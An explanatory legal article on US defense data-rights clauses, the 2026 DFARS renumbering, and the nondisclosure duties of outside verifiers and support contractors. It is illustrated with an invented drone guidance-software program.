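# Government data rights and nondisclosure terms for outside review of contractor software and AI models

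## How an outside reviewer gets to see a contractor's code

Data rights are the licenses under which the United States government uses, and sometimes shares, the technical information and software that its contractors create and still own. These licenses matter most when someone outside both organizations has to review the material, as when a military program office hires an engineering firm to find faults in another company's flight software. Contract clauses then govern what the firm may read, how it may use the material and whom it may tell. The Defense Department rewrote its version of these clauses in early 2026. The same questions now come up for artificial intelligence (AI) models, because their developers treat the model weights, the numbers learned in training, as proprietary.

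Engineers call this kind of checking independent verification and validation. Verifying software means checking that it meets its written requirements, and validating it means checking that it does the job its users need. The work is independent when the reviewers do not depend on the developers for their technical judgment, management or budget.

### Three parties, two contracts

An outside review involves the government, a developer that claims its software as proprietary, and a verifier. Under a development contract, the government pays the developer to build a working system, and the developer grants the government a license. Under a separate review contract, the verifier examines the system on the government's behalf and reports what it finds.

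The developer and the verifier may have no contract with each other, and most of the law in this area exists because of that gap. The developer's most valuable files go to a company that it did not choose and may never have dealt with. If the files leak, the developer has no agreement of its own to sue under unless the government has required the verifier to accept one. This is usually a standard nondisclosure agreement or an equivalent clause in the review contract.

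Take an invented program, Sandpiper, which supplies the guidance software for a small unmanned aircraft. It has three modules:

- The navigation module works out the aircraft's position from its sensors. The developer wrote it at its own expense, years before it won the contract.
- The steering module turns position errors into commands for the control surfaces. The developer and the government shared the cost.
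- The telemetry module records flight data and transmits it to the ground. The government paid for all of it.

The developer has never sold or offered any of this to the public. The program office worries that small rounding errors in the navigation module could build up on a long flight and carry the aircraft off course, so it hires a verifier to check. To do this properly, the verifier needs the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write.

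### Owning, delivering, looking and passing on

The government does not own the software a contractor develops for it, even when it paid for all of the development, as the legal newsletter The Intellectual Property Strategist (2026) points out. The replacement rules in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) issued in January 2026, give the government an irrevocable license and leave the contractor every right not granted. The Sandpiper developer therefore owns all three modules, including the telemetry module. Who paid affects only how broad the government's license is.

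A license does not oblige the developer to deliver the software, a point program offices have often missed. *Better Buying Power* (2014), a leaflet by the Defense Department's Open Systems Architecture Data Rights Team, warned program managers that the standard clauses do not require delivery and that each contract must list what the developer has to hand over. The 2026 text keeps that arrangement. Contracting officers must specify the software and documents to be delivered, the schedule, and the procedures for deciding whether a delivery is acceptable. As far as practicable, they must also give each item its own line and price. Separate pricing makes source code that nobody plans to read this year look like an easy saving to a program office with a tight budget. Department policy also favors buying less, since the department is to acquire only the data, software and rights needed to meet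 agency needs.

Suppose the Sandpiper contract ordered only executable versions of the three modules and an operator's manual. The government would then have no copy of the telemetry module's source code, even though it holds the widest possible license to it. The verifier would be allowed to read every line, but the government would have no source code to give it.

The deferred ordering clause is a partial remedy. It lets the government order material up to three years after it accepts the last of the other items under the contract or after the contract is terminated, whichever is later. The clause covers only material "generated" in performing the contract, which the Department of War defines as first created in that performance. That includes the telemetry source code but not the navigation module, which was written years earlier and is the one the program office is worried about. For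 needs that are uncertain at the start, *Better Buying Power* recommended a priced option, in which the developer quotes a price for the extra files while it is still competing for the work and the government decides later whether to buy them.

The developer might instead grant only access, letting a government engineer read the navigation code on a screen at the developer's plant without handing over a copy. This can settle a narrow question quickly, but the engineer depends on the developer's goodwill and may be unable to run analysis tools on the code or go back to it when a new fault turns up in flight. According to the 2014 leaflet, "Mere access may not protect the Government's interests."

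The government can have a complete copy of the navigation source code, with its own staff free to study it, and still lack permission to give that copy to an outside firm. For privately funded software like this, the standard license allows disclosure outside the government only for listed purposes. In the 2026 wording, one of these is the management and oversight of a program, which probably covers a verifier's work. If the parties negotiate a special license instead, it has to state what rights the government has to release the material to others. A program office that waits until after award to settle these rights will be negotiating with a developer that has already won the work and has little reason to make concessions.

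The verifier therefore needs two things from the development contract, and neither is enough without the other. The contract has to provide for delivery of the code, or at least access to it, and the government's license has to extend to outsiders.

### Why the developer insists on secrecy

A patent gives its holder exclusive rights to an invention for a fixed number of years, but the holder must publish the invention. A trade secret has no fixed term and lasts only as long as it stays secret. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1839) protects information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out.

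In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that companies had submitted to a federal agency, the Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right in it. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If the Sandpiper developer let its navigation code go to a verifier that had not promised to keep it confidential, a rival could later argue that the developer had given up the secret. A promise obtained after the files have been sent may come too late.

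Outside review also poses a commercial risk to the developer, because the firms best able to review guidance software are often firms that write it. A firm that reviews the navigation module this year may bid against the developer next year, and its engineers will still know what they read. The defense rules partly address this by limiting one favored category of reviewer, the covered Government support contractor, to firms unaffiliated with the developer or its direct competitors.

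### What the Trade Secrets Act leaves to contract

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, already makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets learned through official work. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and removal from the job. The Act also covers a few people outside the ordinary civil service: those acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents in antitrust investigations, and private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program.

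That list does not include an ordinary contractor's employees. A government engineer who leaks the Sandpiper navigation code risks prosecution, but the Act probably does not cover a verifier's engineer who leaks the same file, even if he works closely with the program office. The developer could not sue under the Act in either case, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it gives private parties no right of action.

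Trade secret law restricts what contractors may disclose. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime for anyone (18 U.S.C. 1832), but prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be injured. An engineer who describes the navigation method in a conference talk, out of vanity or carelessness, would probably avoid conviction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also allows the owner to bring a civil suit. If the person who disclosed the secret received it lawfully, the case is likely to depend on whether that person had a duty to keep it. A signed contract is the clearest way to create that duty and by far the easiest way to prove it.

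An outside verifier is bound to confidentiality mainly by contract, whereas a civil servant is bound by criminal law. Under the defense rules, an agency may not give restricted material to a third party unless the recipient has signed the prescribed nondisclosure agreement or is working under a government contract that already contains the limitations clause, which imposes equivalent duties.

### Technical data and computer software

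License terms differ for technical data and computer software. The Department of War defines computer software to include programs, source code and object code (the machine-readable version), the algorithms, formulae, processes, flow charts and design details behind them, and related material that would let someone rebuild the software. The definition excludes databases and software documentation.

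Technical data means recorded scientific or technical information in any form. It includes software documentation, which these rules define narrowly as owner's and user's manuals, installation and operating instructions, and similar items that explain what the software can do or how to use it. Technical data does not include the software itself or financial, administrative, pricing and management information.

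On Sandpiper, a flow chart of how the navigation module combines its sensor readings counts as software, although no computer could run it, while the operator's manual counts as technical data. A verifier whose contract promises it "the technical data" for the module may therefore expect an account of the algorithm and receive the operator's manual instead. The aircraft's terrain map is a database, which is not software, but it fits the definition of technical data fairly well because it is recorded scientific information. The developer's internal test schedule, which might show that it cut a round of testing short, looks more like management information and may belong to neither class. A verifier that wants the schedule would need the development contract to provide for it separately.

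The rules also treat commercial software differently. Software is commercial if it is developed or regularly used for nongovernmental purposes and the developer has sold, leased or licensed it to the public, has offered to, or will put it on the market in time for delivery under the contract. It still qualifies if it needs only minor modification to meet the government's requirements. The government usually takes commercial software under the developer's customary license, as The Intellectual Property Strategist notes, and the standard clauses on noncommercial software do not apply. Sandpiper, built for one military customer, is noncommercial software, now called "other than commercial computer software."

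### Clause numbers and the status of the 2026 text

Civilian and defense agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the Defense Department adds a supplement, the DFARS. The DFARS data-rights clauses have the prefix 252.227, which lawyers usually drop. The clauses have had new numbers since February 1, 2026, so anyone reading older guidance alongside a new contract needs both sets.

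| Subject of the clause | Old number | 2026 number |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in noncommercial technical data | 7013 | 7989 |
| Rights in noncommercial software | 7014 | 7989 |
| Rights in commercial technical data | 7015 | 7990 |
| Restrictions the developer asserts in its offer | 7017 | 7992 |
| Limits on a contractor that receives another company's marked material | 7025 | 7994 |
| Deferred ordering | 7027 | 7995 |

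The Intellectual Property Strategist confirms the first three rows. The other rows match old and new clauses by title and function. The nondisclosure agreement is still at 227.7103-7 in the regulation. Most existing contracts keep the old clause numbers until the parties modify them, so a verifier hired in 2026 may well work under 7994 while the developer's contract still contains 7014.

The new text is a class deviation, which officially instructs contracting officers to use its wording instead of the codified regulation. It remains in force until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulation. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* describes the wider overhaul as having two phases, deviations first and then formal rulemaking with public comment. The department began preparing for the second phase almost immediately. Under Secretary Michael Duffey wrote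 to defense contractors on February 13, 2026, asking what they would change, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* (2026).

The deviation very probably still stands in October 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, showed it unrevised in April, with its original date of January 21. In May it was still awaiting formal adoption. In September the government proposed a rule on data rights, but for the FAR rather than the DFARS. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would replace much of the civilian framework with one modeled on the defense clauses, including the principle that the source of funding sets the default license. Comments are due by October 19, and the proposal gives no date for a final rule. If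 it is adopted, a verifier working for a civilian agency would work under broadly the same data rights framework as one working on Sandpiper.

Formal rulemaking would also be a chance to fix an inconsistency in the drafting. The Department of War instructs contracting officers to insert clause 7994 when they expect to give a contractor another company's marked "technical data," but the instruction does not mention software. The definition of the license for privately funded software, however, relies on that clause to bind the people who receive the code. A contracting officer who read the instruction literally could leave 7994 out of a contract that covers only code review. The verifier would then have to sign the nondisclosure agreement before seeing any of the navigation module's code.

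## Government licenses based on who paid for the software, 1984 to 1995

The link between funding and licenses began with a dispute over spare parts. In April 1984 the House Committee on Armed Services reported in *Defense Spare Parts Procurement Reform Act* that disclosures of excessive prices for replacement parts had "undermined confidence by the public and Congress" in defense purchasing. The committee wanted more competition, but a second manufacturer could bid on a part only if it knew how to make it, which often required the original manufacturer's drawings.

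The original manufacturer had reason to object if it had designed the part with its own money, because sharing the drawings would let a rival benefit from that investment. Companies that expected this might keep their best designs out of military products.

The committee's bill favored competition. It would have given the government unlimited rights in technical data from contract research and in any software that a contract required a company to develop. If a contract gave the government wider rights after a waiting period, the wait could not have exceeded seven years. A contractor that claimed a restriction without substantial justification would have had to pay the government's costs of contesting it.

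Congress passed a milder law on October 19, 1984. It applied to solicitations issued more than a year later, according to the U.S. Code's *Rights in technical data* (2016). The law added sections 2320 and 2321 to title 10, which covers the armed forces. Jonathan Etherton of the National Defense Industrial Association, a contractors' trade group, compiled the successive versions of both sections. His *Evolution of 10 USC 2320* shows that section 2320 originally left the parties' rights to regulation. The officials who wrote the regulation had to consider small-business policy and the benefits of competition as well as who paid for development. The seven-year limit remained only as an optional target for negotiators. Etherton's *Evolution of 10 USC 2321* reprints section 2321, which required contractors to be ready to justify in writing any restriction they claimed.

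Two amendments then made the government's rights depend on who paid for development. In 1986 Congress gave the government unlimited rights in technical data about items developed exclusively with federal money. For items developed exclusively at private expense, it let the contractor restrict disclosure outside the government, with some exceptions. It also barred agencies from requiring companies to give up those rights to win a contract. In 1987 Congress specified that a company's spending on independent research and on preparing bids did not count as federal money. A law of January 1, 2021 moved the main provision to section 3771, according to the U.S. Code's *Rights in Technical Data*. The successors to the two original sections are 3771 to 3775 and 3781 to 3786.

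The House bill had covered software, but the Defense Department took the position in 1995 that section 2320 did not cover it. The funding test for source code therefore rests on a regulation that the department wrote to match the statute. In principle, the department could change the test for code without waiting for Congress, but it could not do so for software manuals, which are technical data.

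### The rule of June 1995

The present structure dates from the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Rights in Technical Data* (1995), a final rule published on June 28 of that year. The department had received 286 comments from 43 commenters on its 1994 proposal. The 2026 text merges the separate 1995 rules for noncommercial technical data and software, but it keeps the same four standard licenses:

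- **Unlimited rights** apply when the government paid for all of the development. The government may use, change and disclose the material for any purpose, and may let others do the same, even commercially.
- **Government purpose rights** apply when both sides paid. The government may do what it likes with the material internally, but may share it outside only for government purposes. These include holding a competition for the next contract.
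- **Limited rights** apply to technical data about items developed entirely at private expense. The government may use the data internally, though not to manufacture the item, and may share it outside only with the owner's permission or under a few exceptions, such as emergency repair.
- **Restricted rights** apply to noncommercial software developed entirely at private expense. They limit even the government's internal use.

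Under the Defense Department's 1988 regulations, the government received unlimited rights in data about a privately funded item if a government contract had required the item's development. Seven commenters, in nearly identical letters, argued that the original manufacturer should not own data from developing a defense product, and others warned that competition would suffer without the contract-requirement test. Supporters of dropping the test included the American Bar Association and a large manufacturer. The department dropped it in 1995, arguing that the change would protect private investment and encourage small companies with new technology to sell to the government. Since then, a company that pays for development itself can restrict the government's rights in the resulting data even if its contract required the work.

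Government purpose rights drew 40 comments, more than any other subject. They normally last five years, after which the government has unlimited rights. Some commenters thought five years was too short or wanted the period to start when the work was finished or paid for. The department replied that the parties could negotiate a longer period, and that a limited period gave the developer the first chance to sell its work without keeping others out indefinitely.

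The period begins when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that requires the development. If the Sandpiper developer signed in March 2023 and delivered the steering module in September 2026, its commercial head start would end in March 2028, only eighteen months after delivery. A developer that needs longer has to raise this before it delivers the software.

One commenter wanted to abolish unlimited rights, arguing that government purpose rights covered everything the government needed. The Department of Defense did not see how unlimited rights harmed a company when taxpayers had paid for all of the development.

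The parties may also negotiate a special license. The developer does not have to grant more than the standard license, and the government may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software. A commenter proposed requiring negotiation whenever both sides had paid, but the department kept government purpose rights as the default. Nash and Felder (2024) expected negotiated licenses to replace that default in most cases, according to their class slides, *Demystifying IP/Data Rights in Government Contracts*, but the 2026 text did not make that change.

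### How to count the money

Applying the funding test means deciding when development was complete, which costs count as private and how finely to divide the software.

A computer program counts as developed once it has run successfully and passed enough testing for a reasonable expert to expect it to do its job. For other software, such as an algorithm on paper, testing or analysis must support the same conclusion. The Sandpiper navigation module met this standard years before the government contract, so its development was private. If the developer had started the contract with only an untested draft and spent contract money making it work, the module's funding would probably have been mixed.

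Companies put costs that do not belong to a single contract, such as general research, into indirect cost pools and spread them over all their work. Development charged entirely to these pools counts as private expense, even though the price of a government contract may include a share of those costs.

Several of the 24 comments on this point predicted that developers would move costs into overhead to keep data from competitors. The department answered that its accounting rules already prevented this. Apart from minor amounts, a company must treat any cost it can identify with one contract as a direct cost of that contract, and it must treat similar costs consistently. The department also rejected a ceiling above which indirect development costs would count as mixed funding, because officials had no fair way to set one before awarding the contract.

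Nash and Felder still listed it as an open question whether a contractor can choose to do work under its independent research budget, instead of under a contract, to call the expense private. They also asked how to classify government money that arrives through a grant or cooperative agreement.

A loss on a fixed-price contract does not give the developer a stronger claim. If the government agreed to pay $10 million for the telemetry module and the developer spent $12 million completing it, the extra $2 million would not make the funding mixed, and the government would still have unlimited rights.

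Officials are supposed to apply the test to the smallest part of the software they can practicably separate, such as a subroutine that performs one function. This lets a developer protect a privately funded component inside a jointly funded product. If the Sandpiper developer had itself paid for the steering module's noise filter, and could show which costs belonged to the filter, the government would receive restricted rights in the filter and government purpose rights in the rest of the module. A verifier could then freely use nearly all the steering code for its government work but would still face limits on the filter, even if an error began there.

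When nobody can separate the government's spending from the contractor's, the government gets government purpose rights whether it paid 2 percent or 98 percent. Commenters complained that a token contribution from either side could change the license. Some wanted the contractor to pay at least half before it could restrict commercial use, and one proposed a formula linking the length of the restriction to the developer's share. The department thought measuring shares would be impracticable. It added that late accounting corrections could leave copies of the same data marked with different expiration dates.

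### What restricted rights allow

Restricted rights cover Sandpiper's navigation module. The August 2025 version of clause 7014, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), contains seven permissions:

1. The government may run a program on one computer at a time. Unless the contract allows it, the government may not share the program among several terminals or processors.
2. It may transfer the program to another agency without asking the developer, provided that it destroys its own copies and notifies the licensor.
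3. It may make a reasonable number of copies for backup, archiving, modification and the other permitted uses. The 1995 rule allowed only the minimum number.
4. It may modify the software, but the same limits on use and disclosure apply to the modified version.
5. It may let service contractors use the software to diagnose and correct faults, to combine the program with others, or to respond to an urgent tactical situation. It must notify the developer, and the contractor must accept confidentiality duties.
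6. It may let contractors use or modify the software for emergency repair or overhaul, again subject to confidentiality duties.
7. It may share the software for management and oversight, including with covered Government support contractors, under conditions that the department added after 1995.

The one-computer limit was a concession to buyers in 1995, because the earlier rules had tied software to a particular machine. The limit can still cause trouble, and one commenter gave the example of engine-control software that runs throughout a fleet of aircraft. The department replied that a program office that needs this must say so in the contract, so that the developer can design and price the software accordingly.

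Small rounding errors may appear only after thousands of simulated flights, which a verifier would normally run on many processors at once. Under the standard license, running them this way would require extra permission in the Sandpiper contract, which the program office should probably also request before award.

The fifth permission covers service contractors, whose work is close to a verifier's. But it refers to contractors that "diagnose and correct" faults, and an independent verifier might only report them and leave the developer to fix the code. The developer could then argue that the permission does not cover the review.

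The clause also restricts decompiling, which means reconstructing readable code from the machine version. The government must not let an outside recipient decompile the software "for any other purpose," which could leave room for decompiling as part of a permitted repair. But the standard nondisclosure agreement forbids the recipient to decompile restricted software at all, so a verifier that receives only the machine-readable navigation module should not assume it may reconstruct the source code.

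### What the government may share whoever paid

The government gets unlimited rights in some material regardless of who paid for it. Test results are the most useful of this material for outside review. If a contract specifies a study, analysis or test as part of the work, the government has unlimited rights in the resulting data. One commenter wanted to limit this rule to data developed exclusively with government money. The Department of Defense refused, reasoning that when the government specifies the work in a contract, it clearly intends to pay for all of it.

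Suppose the Sandpiper contract requires the developer to simulate 200 flights with the navigation module and report the position error on each. The government could give those results to any verifier. The verifier might learn from them that the error grows with flight length, but would still need the source code to find out why. This rule would not cover results from tests the developer ran on its own before the contract.

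The government also gets unlimited rights in the software documentation that a contract requires the developer to deliver. When two commenters questioned this, the department replied that people need these manuals to operate the software. The government gets the same rights in data describing an item's form, fit and function, and in data needed for installation, operation, maintenance or training, except for detailed manufacturing or process data.

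Several other exceptions apply to both software and technical data. The government has unlimited rights in corrections to material it supplied, in material that is publicly available or that the developer released without restrictions, and in material whose restrictions have expired. It also keeps any unlimited rights it acquired under an earlier contract.

The Department of War's 2026 text has a drafting error in its description of the exceptions for privately funded software. It refers contracting officers to items 12 through 15 of the list of unlimited rights, but the list ends at item 11. The department probably meant items 6 through 9, which correspond to the exceptions in the 1995 rule. Until the department corrects the reference, a developer could dispute which exceptions apply to its code.

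### Sandpiper before and after year five

The table assumes that the contract requires delivery of all three modules and that the parties have not negotiated special licenses. Year five ends five years after the parties signed the contract for the steering work.

| Module and funding | License | Sharing before the end of year five | Sharing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: developer | Restricted rights | Only for listed purposes, such as correcting faults or emergency repair | No change |
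| Steering: both | Government purpose rights | Any government purpose, but no commercial use | Any purpose, including commercial use |
| Telemetry: government | Unlimited rights | Any purpose, including commercial use | No change |

Government engineers may use the steering and telemetry modules freely within the government. They may study and modify the navigation module, but they have to follow the limits on copies and computers, which have no standard expiration date.

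Before the end of year five, the program office could give the steering code to a verifier, or to the developer's rivals so that they could bid on the next version of the aircraft. The usual confidentiality duties would bind any recipient. After year five, the government could let a rival put the steering code into a civilian drone. It could allow the same use of the telemetry code from the day of delivery.

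### Commercial software after the 1994 reform

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 encouraged agencies to buy products already on the market, and the 1995 rule adopted its approach to defining commercial products. For commercial software, the department dropped the funding test and did not replace it with a standard clause. The developer's customary license governs unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. In those cases the parties may negotiate, but the government cannot force the developer to grant more rights or to provide technical information that the developer does not normally give customers.

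Two commenters wanted to classify software as commercial by who had paid for it instead of by its market. The Department of Defense rejected this as inconsistent with the 1994 Act. It also responded to the concern that a company could escape the government's license by selling software developed with public money, explaining that the government keeps whatever rights it obtained under the development contract, even if the software later becomes commercial.

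A commercial license can be worse for a verifier than restricted rights. Suppose the developer had been selling the navigation module to civilian drone makers in machine-readable form, under a license that forbade customers to share it. The government would normally buy it on the same terms, with no standard right to let a service contractor diagnose faults and no right to insist on the source code. AI developers that sell their models to the public may be able to claim the same treatment.

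The department accepted this drawback to attract commercial suppliers. When a commenter asked it to allow disclosure of commercial technical data to third parties for operation and maintenance, it declined because disclosure might harm the supplier's financial interest. The department may still buy that permission if the supplier agrees to sell it.

### Whether funding is the right test

The best argument for the funding test is that it protects private investment. A company can spend its own money on guidance software knowing that a later sale to the military will not automatically give a rival the source code. The test also gives the public broad use of work it paid for, and the parties can usually determine the license from accounting records without arguing about how valuable or secret the software is.

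Congress has also considered more than who paid. Under the Small Business Innovation Research program, the government pays small companies to develop new technology, but for 20 years it normally receives only limited rights in the data and restricted rights in the software, because Congress put helping small companies ahead of the usual claim of the party that paid. Congress also directed the department to set up a panel on the wider system, and the Government-Industry Advisory Panel on Technical Data Rights' *2018 Report* (2018) recommended changes to both statutes that date from 1984.

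The main weakness of the test for outside review is that it depends on who paid for the software, not on the harm a fault could cause. An error in Sandpiper's telemetry module might spoil a flight record, while an error in the navigation module could send the aircraft off course. Yet the government can share the telemetry code with anyone and may share the navigation code only for a few purposes. If the developer had charged the navigation work directly to the contract, an error in the code would be just as dangerous, but the government could have the code checked much more easily.

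Who paid was a reasonable basis for setting license rights in the spare-parts dispute because the company receiving the drawings intended to make the part and take sales from its designer. A verifier does not need to compete with the developer, and if it is independent and keeps the code confidential, the developer's investment loses little value. That is a good reason to make disclosure for review depend on who receives the software and what they promise, as the later exception for support contractors does.

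## Nondisclosure duties of outside reviewers and support contractors, 1995 to 2013

Before a verifier receives restricted code, it must be bound by either the standard use and nondisclosure agreement or the limitations clause. Both date from the 1995 rule and have much in common, but they differ on some points that affect a code review, including how long the verifier may keep the files and whether it may take apart a program it receives only in machine-readable form.

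Neither document widens the government's license, so the government cannot share material with outsiders the license does not cover, even if they promise secrecy. This seriously hindered firms that advised program offices until Congress created an exception for them in 2009.

### The use and nondisclosure agreement

The recipient, but not the developer, signs the agreement in return for the material. An attachment identifies the material, and the Department of War requires the government to add specific conditions of use for anything it holds under limited or restricted rights. The rest of the agreement is standard text in eight numbered paragraphs.

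The limits that paragraph 1 places on the recipient depend on the license. While Sandpiper's steering module is under government purpose rights, the verifier may use it only for government purposes. The verifier may pass the code to current or prospective subcontractors and suppliers that need it to bid on or perform work for the verifier, but each must first sign a similar agreement.

The terms for the navigation module, which the government holds under restricted rights, are much tighter. The verifier may use the code only to perform contracts whose numbers appear on the form, which has room for several. It may not enhance, decompile, disassemble, reverse engineer or time-share the code, or run it on more than one computer at a time. It must get the developer's written permission to show the code to others.

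The attachment sets out the permitted uses of technical data under limited rights. If the parties to the development contract negotiated a special license, the contracting officer writes the matching terms into the form.

A recipient of limited rights data or restricted software must also notify the developer "promptly" that it has signed. The notice must identify the material, the date and place of receipt, and the government office that supplied it. The Sandpiper developer would learn who was reading its navigation code, though possibly only after the recipient had the files, and the agreement gives the developer no right to object. The agreement requires no notice for the steering module.

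Paragraph 2 requires operating procedures and physical security measures to prevent inadvertent disclosure, but sets no standard for them. One verifier might keep the code on an isolated computer in a locked room, while another might rely on passwords and a visitors' log. Until a leak occurred, the developer could not easily show that either had broken the agreement.

Under paragraph 3, the recipient takes the material "as is." If the program office sends an outdated version of the navigation code, the verifier has no claim under this agreement, although it may have one under its review contract. Paragraph 4 lets the recipient make a separate agreement with the developer about using the material, so a verifier could get the developer's consent to work that the standard text forbids.

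Paragraph 5 requires the recipient to indemnify the government (cover its losses) against every claim arising from misuse or unauthorized disclosure by the recipient or anyone the recipient gave the material to. It sets no cap on the amount. If a verifier's subcontractor posted the navigation code online and the developer sued the government, the verifier would have to pay the government's legal fees and any damages. A large engineering company may accept that risk as a cost of doing business, but a small testing laboratory with the right specialists may not be able to.

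Paragraph 6 makes the developer a third-party beneficiary, someone who may enforce a contract without having signed it. This creates a legal link between the developer and the verifier that would otherwise be missing. The developer may seek damages for any breach or otherwise enforce the agreement, and may also proceed against anyone to whom the recipient disclosed the material. A court might hesitate to allow a claim against such a person if they never agreed to the terms.

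Under paragraphs 7 and 8, the recipient must destroy the material and all copies within 30 days after an end date written on the form. The recipient must also ensure that everyone it gave the material to does the same by that deadline, and must tell the developer that the material has been destroyed. The duty of confidentiality continues after the end date.

A verifier should think about this date before it signs. Its report may quote lines of source code, and its working files almost certainly will. Those passages are probably copies that it must destroy, even though it may need them to defend its findings. If a Sandpiper aircraft strayed off course two years after the review, the verifier could not re-examine the code unless the program office supplied it again. A later end date would avoid that problem, but the developer's code would stay outside the government for longer.

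### Support firms before 2009

Program offices often hire engineering firms to help oversee a developer's work. These firms may need to read design documents that the developer and its suppliers prepared at their own expense. Before Congress acted, the government usually could not give the firms these documents.

The limited rights license was the obstacle to support contractors' access to technical data. The Defense Department explained in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Government Support Contractor Access to Technical Data* (2011) that a support contractor counted as an outsider under this license, and that no exception then in the statute covered routine advice to a program office.

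A support firm therefore needed written permission from each company that had restricted its data. If Sandpiper contained privately designed parts from twelve suppliers, a firm reviewing the whole aircraft might need twelve permissions. A supplier could hold up part of the review by refusing, whether to hide a problem or out of legal caution.

The position for software was a little better, because restricted rights already allowed some disclosure to service contractors that corrected faults.

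### What section 821 changed

Section 821 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 became law and took effect on October 28, 2009. It added an exception that let the government give a covered Government support contractor any technical data delivered under a contract without the developer's permission, which had previously been required. The contractor could use the data for the "sole purpose" of giving the government independent and impartial advice or technical assistance on managing and overseeing the program to which the data related.

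To protect the developer, Congress required the support contractor to agree in its government contract to use the data only for the purposes stated there, to take all reasonable steps to protect it, and to sign a nondisclosure agreement with the company that held the rights. The contractor could not use the data to compete against that company, and it had to acknowledge that both the government and the developer might take legal action over a breach.

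Like the rest of section 2320, the exception applied only to technical data. The Defense Department extended it to noncommercial software on its own authority, citing a longstanding policy of treating such software like technical data where appropriate. It did not extend the exception to commercial software because the regulation had no comparable disclosure rules for it. The statute therefore covers a verifier's access, as a support contractor, to drawings of a privately designed part, but only the regulation covers its access to Sandpiper's navigation code.

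The exception also left out business records. A commenter asked how it would fit with the department's separate arrangements for earned value management data, which track a project's cost and progress against its plan. The department replied in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2013), that these records were outside the rule's scope. General procurement rules on access to proprietary information continued to govern them. A verifier checking whether the Sandpiper developer had cut its testing short to save money could not rely on section 821 to see the budget.

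The department issued the interim rule on March 2, 2011, and made it effective the same day, before asking for comments. It gave as its reason that the statute was already in force, although the statute had been enacted more than sixteen months earlier. Four respondents commented. The final rule followed on May 22, 2013, and much of its text remains in the 2026 version.

### Who qualifies as a covered Government support contractor

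The definition has four conditions, which have hardly changed since 2011:

- **Primary purpose.** The main purpose of the firm's contract must be to give independent and impartial advice or technical assistance directly to the government, in support of its management and oversight of a program. A contract mainly for supplying a product or carrying out part of the program does not qualify.
- **No affiliation with the developer's team.** The firm may not have an affiliation with the prime contractor or with a first-tier subcontractor, meaning one that the prime contractor hires directly.
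- **No affiliation with a direct competitor.** This covers competitors of the prime contractor and of its first-tier subcontractors in the type of product or service that the program involves.
- **The limitations clause.** The firm must receive the material to perform a government contract that contains this clause.

A company that the Sandpiper program office hires only to review flight software should meet the first condition. A company hired to build the aircraft's ground simulator, with code review added as a small task, probably would not, even if the same engineers did the review. The program office could avoid the problem by giving the review its own contract.

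The conditions on affiliation exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers. A firm whose parent company sells guidance software for small drones would know where to look for errors, but the parent is likely to be a direct competitor of the Sandpiper developer. Under the 2013 rule, the ban has limits further down the supply chain. One respondent wanted the rule to address ties that a support contractor could have to lower-tier subcontractors. The department said that the statute allowed such ties and that narrowing the definition would be inconsistent with it. A verifier whose sister company makes a chip for one of Sandpiper's sensor suppliers might therefore qualify.

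Two other respondents thought the rule did too little about conflicts of interest. A support contractor that did not compete with the developer could still use what it had read to steer the government toward a buying strategy that benefited itself. A large defense company might also offer support services through one division and compete through another, and the respondent who raised this suggested that the department perhaps rely less on contractors. The department replied that separate rules on organizational conflicts of interest already restricted such advice and that its reliance on contractors was beyond the scope of the rule.

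The 2026 definition of restricted rights may have weakened the link between covered support contractor status and access to software. Under the 2013 wording, a contractor needed that status to receive restricted code for management and oversight. The Department of War now allows disclosure for that purpose to "a person authorized to receive" restricted software, "including" in the performance of covered support contracts. The word "including" suggests that other contractors may also qualify, although the text does not specify who authorizes them. On that reading, a verifier with ties to a competitor could receive the navigation code without the duties that apply only to covered support contractors. The Sandpiper developer would have good reason to contest that reading. For technical data under limited rights, the corresponding exception still names only the covered support contractor.

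### Duties under the limitations clause

The limitations clause is part of the verifier's own contract with the government. Any contractor working under it may use, modify, copy, run or display restricted software only to perform that contract, and may not disclose the software to an unauthorized person without the developer's written permission. The contractor must also indemnify the government, on much the same terms as in the standard agreement.

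A covered Government support contractor also agrees to use the material only to advise the government on the program concerned, and not to compete for any government or private contract. This restriction is broader than the statute, which barred competition against the company that held the rights. For example, the Sandpiper verifier could not use the navigation code to win a contract even if the Sandpiper developer had no interest in that contract.

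The support contractor must also take all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorized disclosure. It must ensure that the developer receives notice within 30 days of the contractor's access or use. The department added the 30-day period in 2013 to give contractors a reasonable time to provide notice. One respondent had asked for a further notice every year, but the department considered that too burdensome. The Sandpiper developer might therefore be notified of a three-year review only once, near the beginning.

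The 2013 final rule also requires every contractor under the clause to ensure that its employees are bound by suitable use and nondisclosure obligations before they see the material. A respondent had wanted developers to be able to insist that a support contractor's employees sign their own nondisclosure agreements. The department thought the clause already implied a duty to bind employees but accepted that contractors might overlook it, so it made the duty explicit.

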